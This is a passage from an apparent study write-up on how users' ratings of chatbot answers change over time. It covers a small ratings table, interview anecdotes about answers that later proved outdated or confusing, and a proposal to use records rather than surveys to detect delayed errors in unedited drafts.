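| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Every rating worsened on balance, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result. The ratings came from only eight people, and 69% of all recorded conversations were about homework. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical of the chatbot, so the study itself may have lowered some ratings.

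The interviews show more clearly how an approved answer can turn out badly. One participant asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and passed on its description to colleagues with complete confidence, but a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. If the participant had used the model's wording unchanged, the edit cost would have been zero. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful, found parts of it confusing and had to look for help on YouTube. Some judgements became more favourable with time. One student read several papers after discussing a project and then rated the chatbot's answer as more accurate than before.

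For a model trained on corrections, the drafts that users left unchanged are the most informative to follow up. Developers should give users the old or new version of the model at random, wait long enough for problems to appear, and then ask a concrete question, such as whether anyone had to correct the text later. Asking whether users trust the model would partly measure their mood. Records are better than surveys where they exist. For example, a hospital can count amended notes, and a software team can count changes it had to undo.

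Such problems may be rare, which makes records more useful still. If 4% of the old version's unedited drafts need a later fix and 3% of the new version's do, detecting the difference takes about 5,300 drafts from each. Few users would answer that many questions, but a records system can collect the data automatically. It may also include the text of the later fix, which the developer can pair with the original draft as a correction of a fault that nobody noticed at the time.
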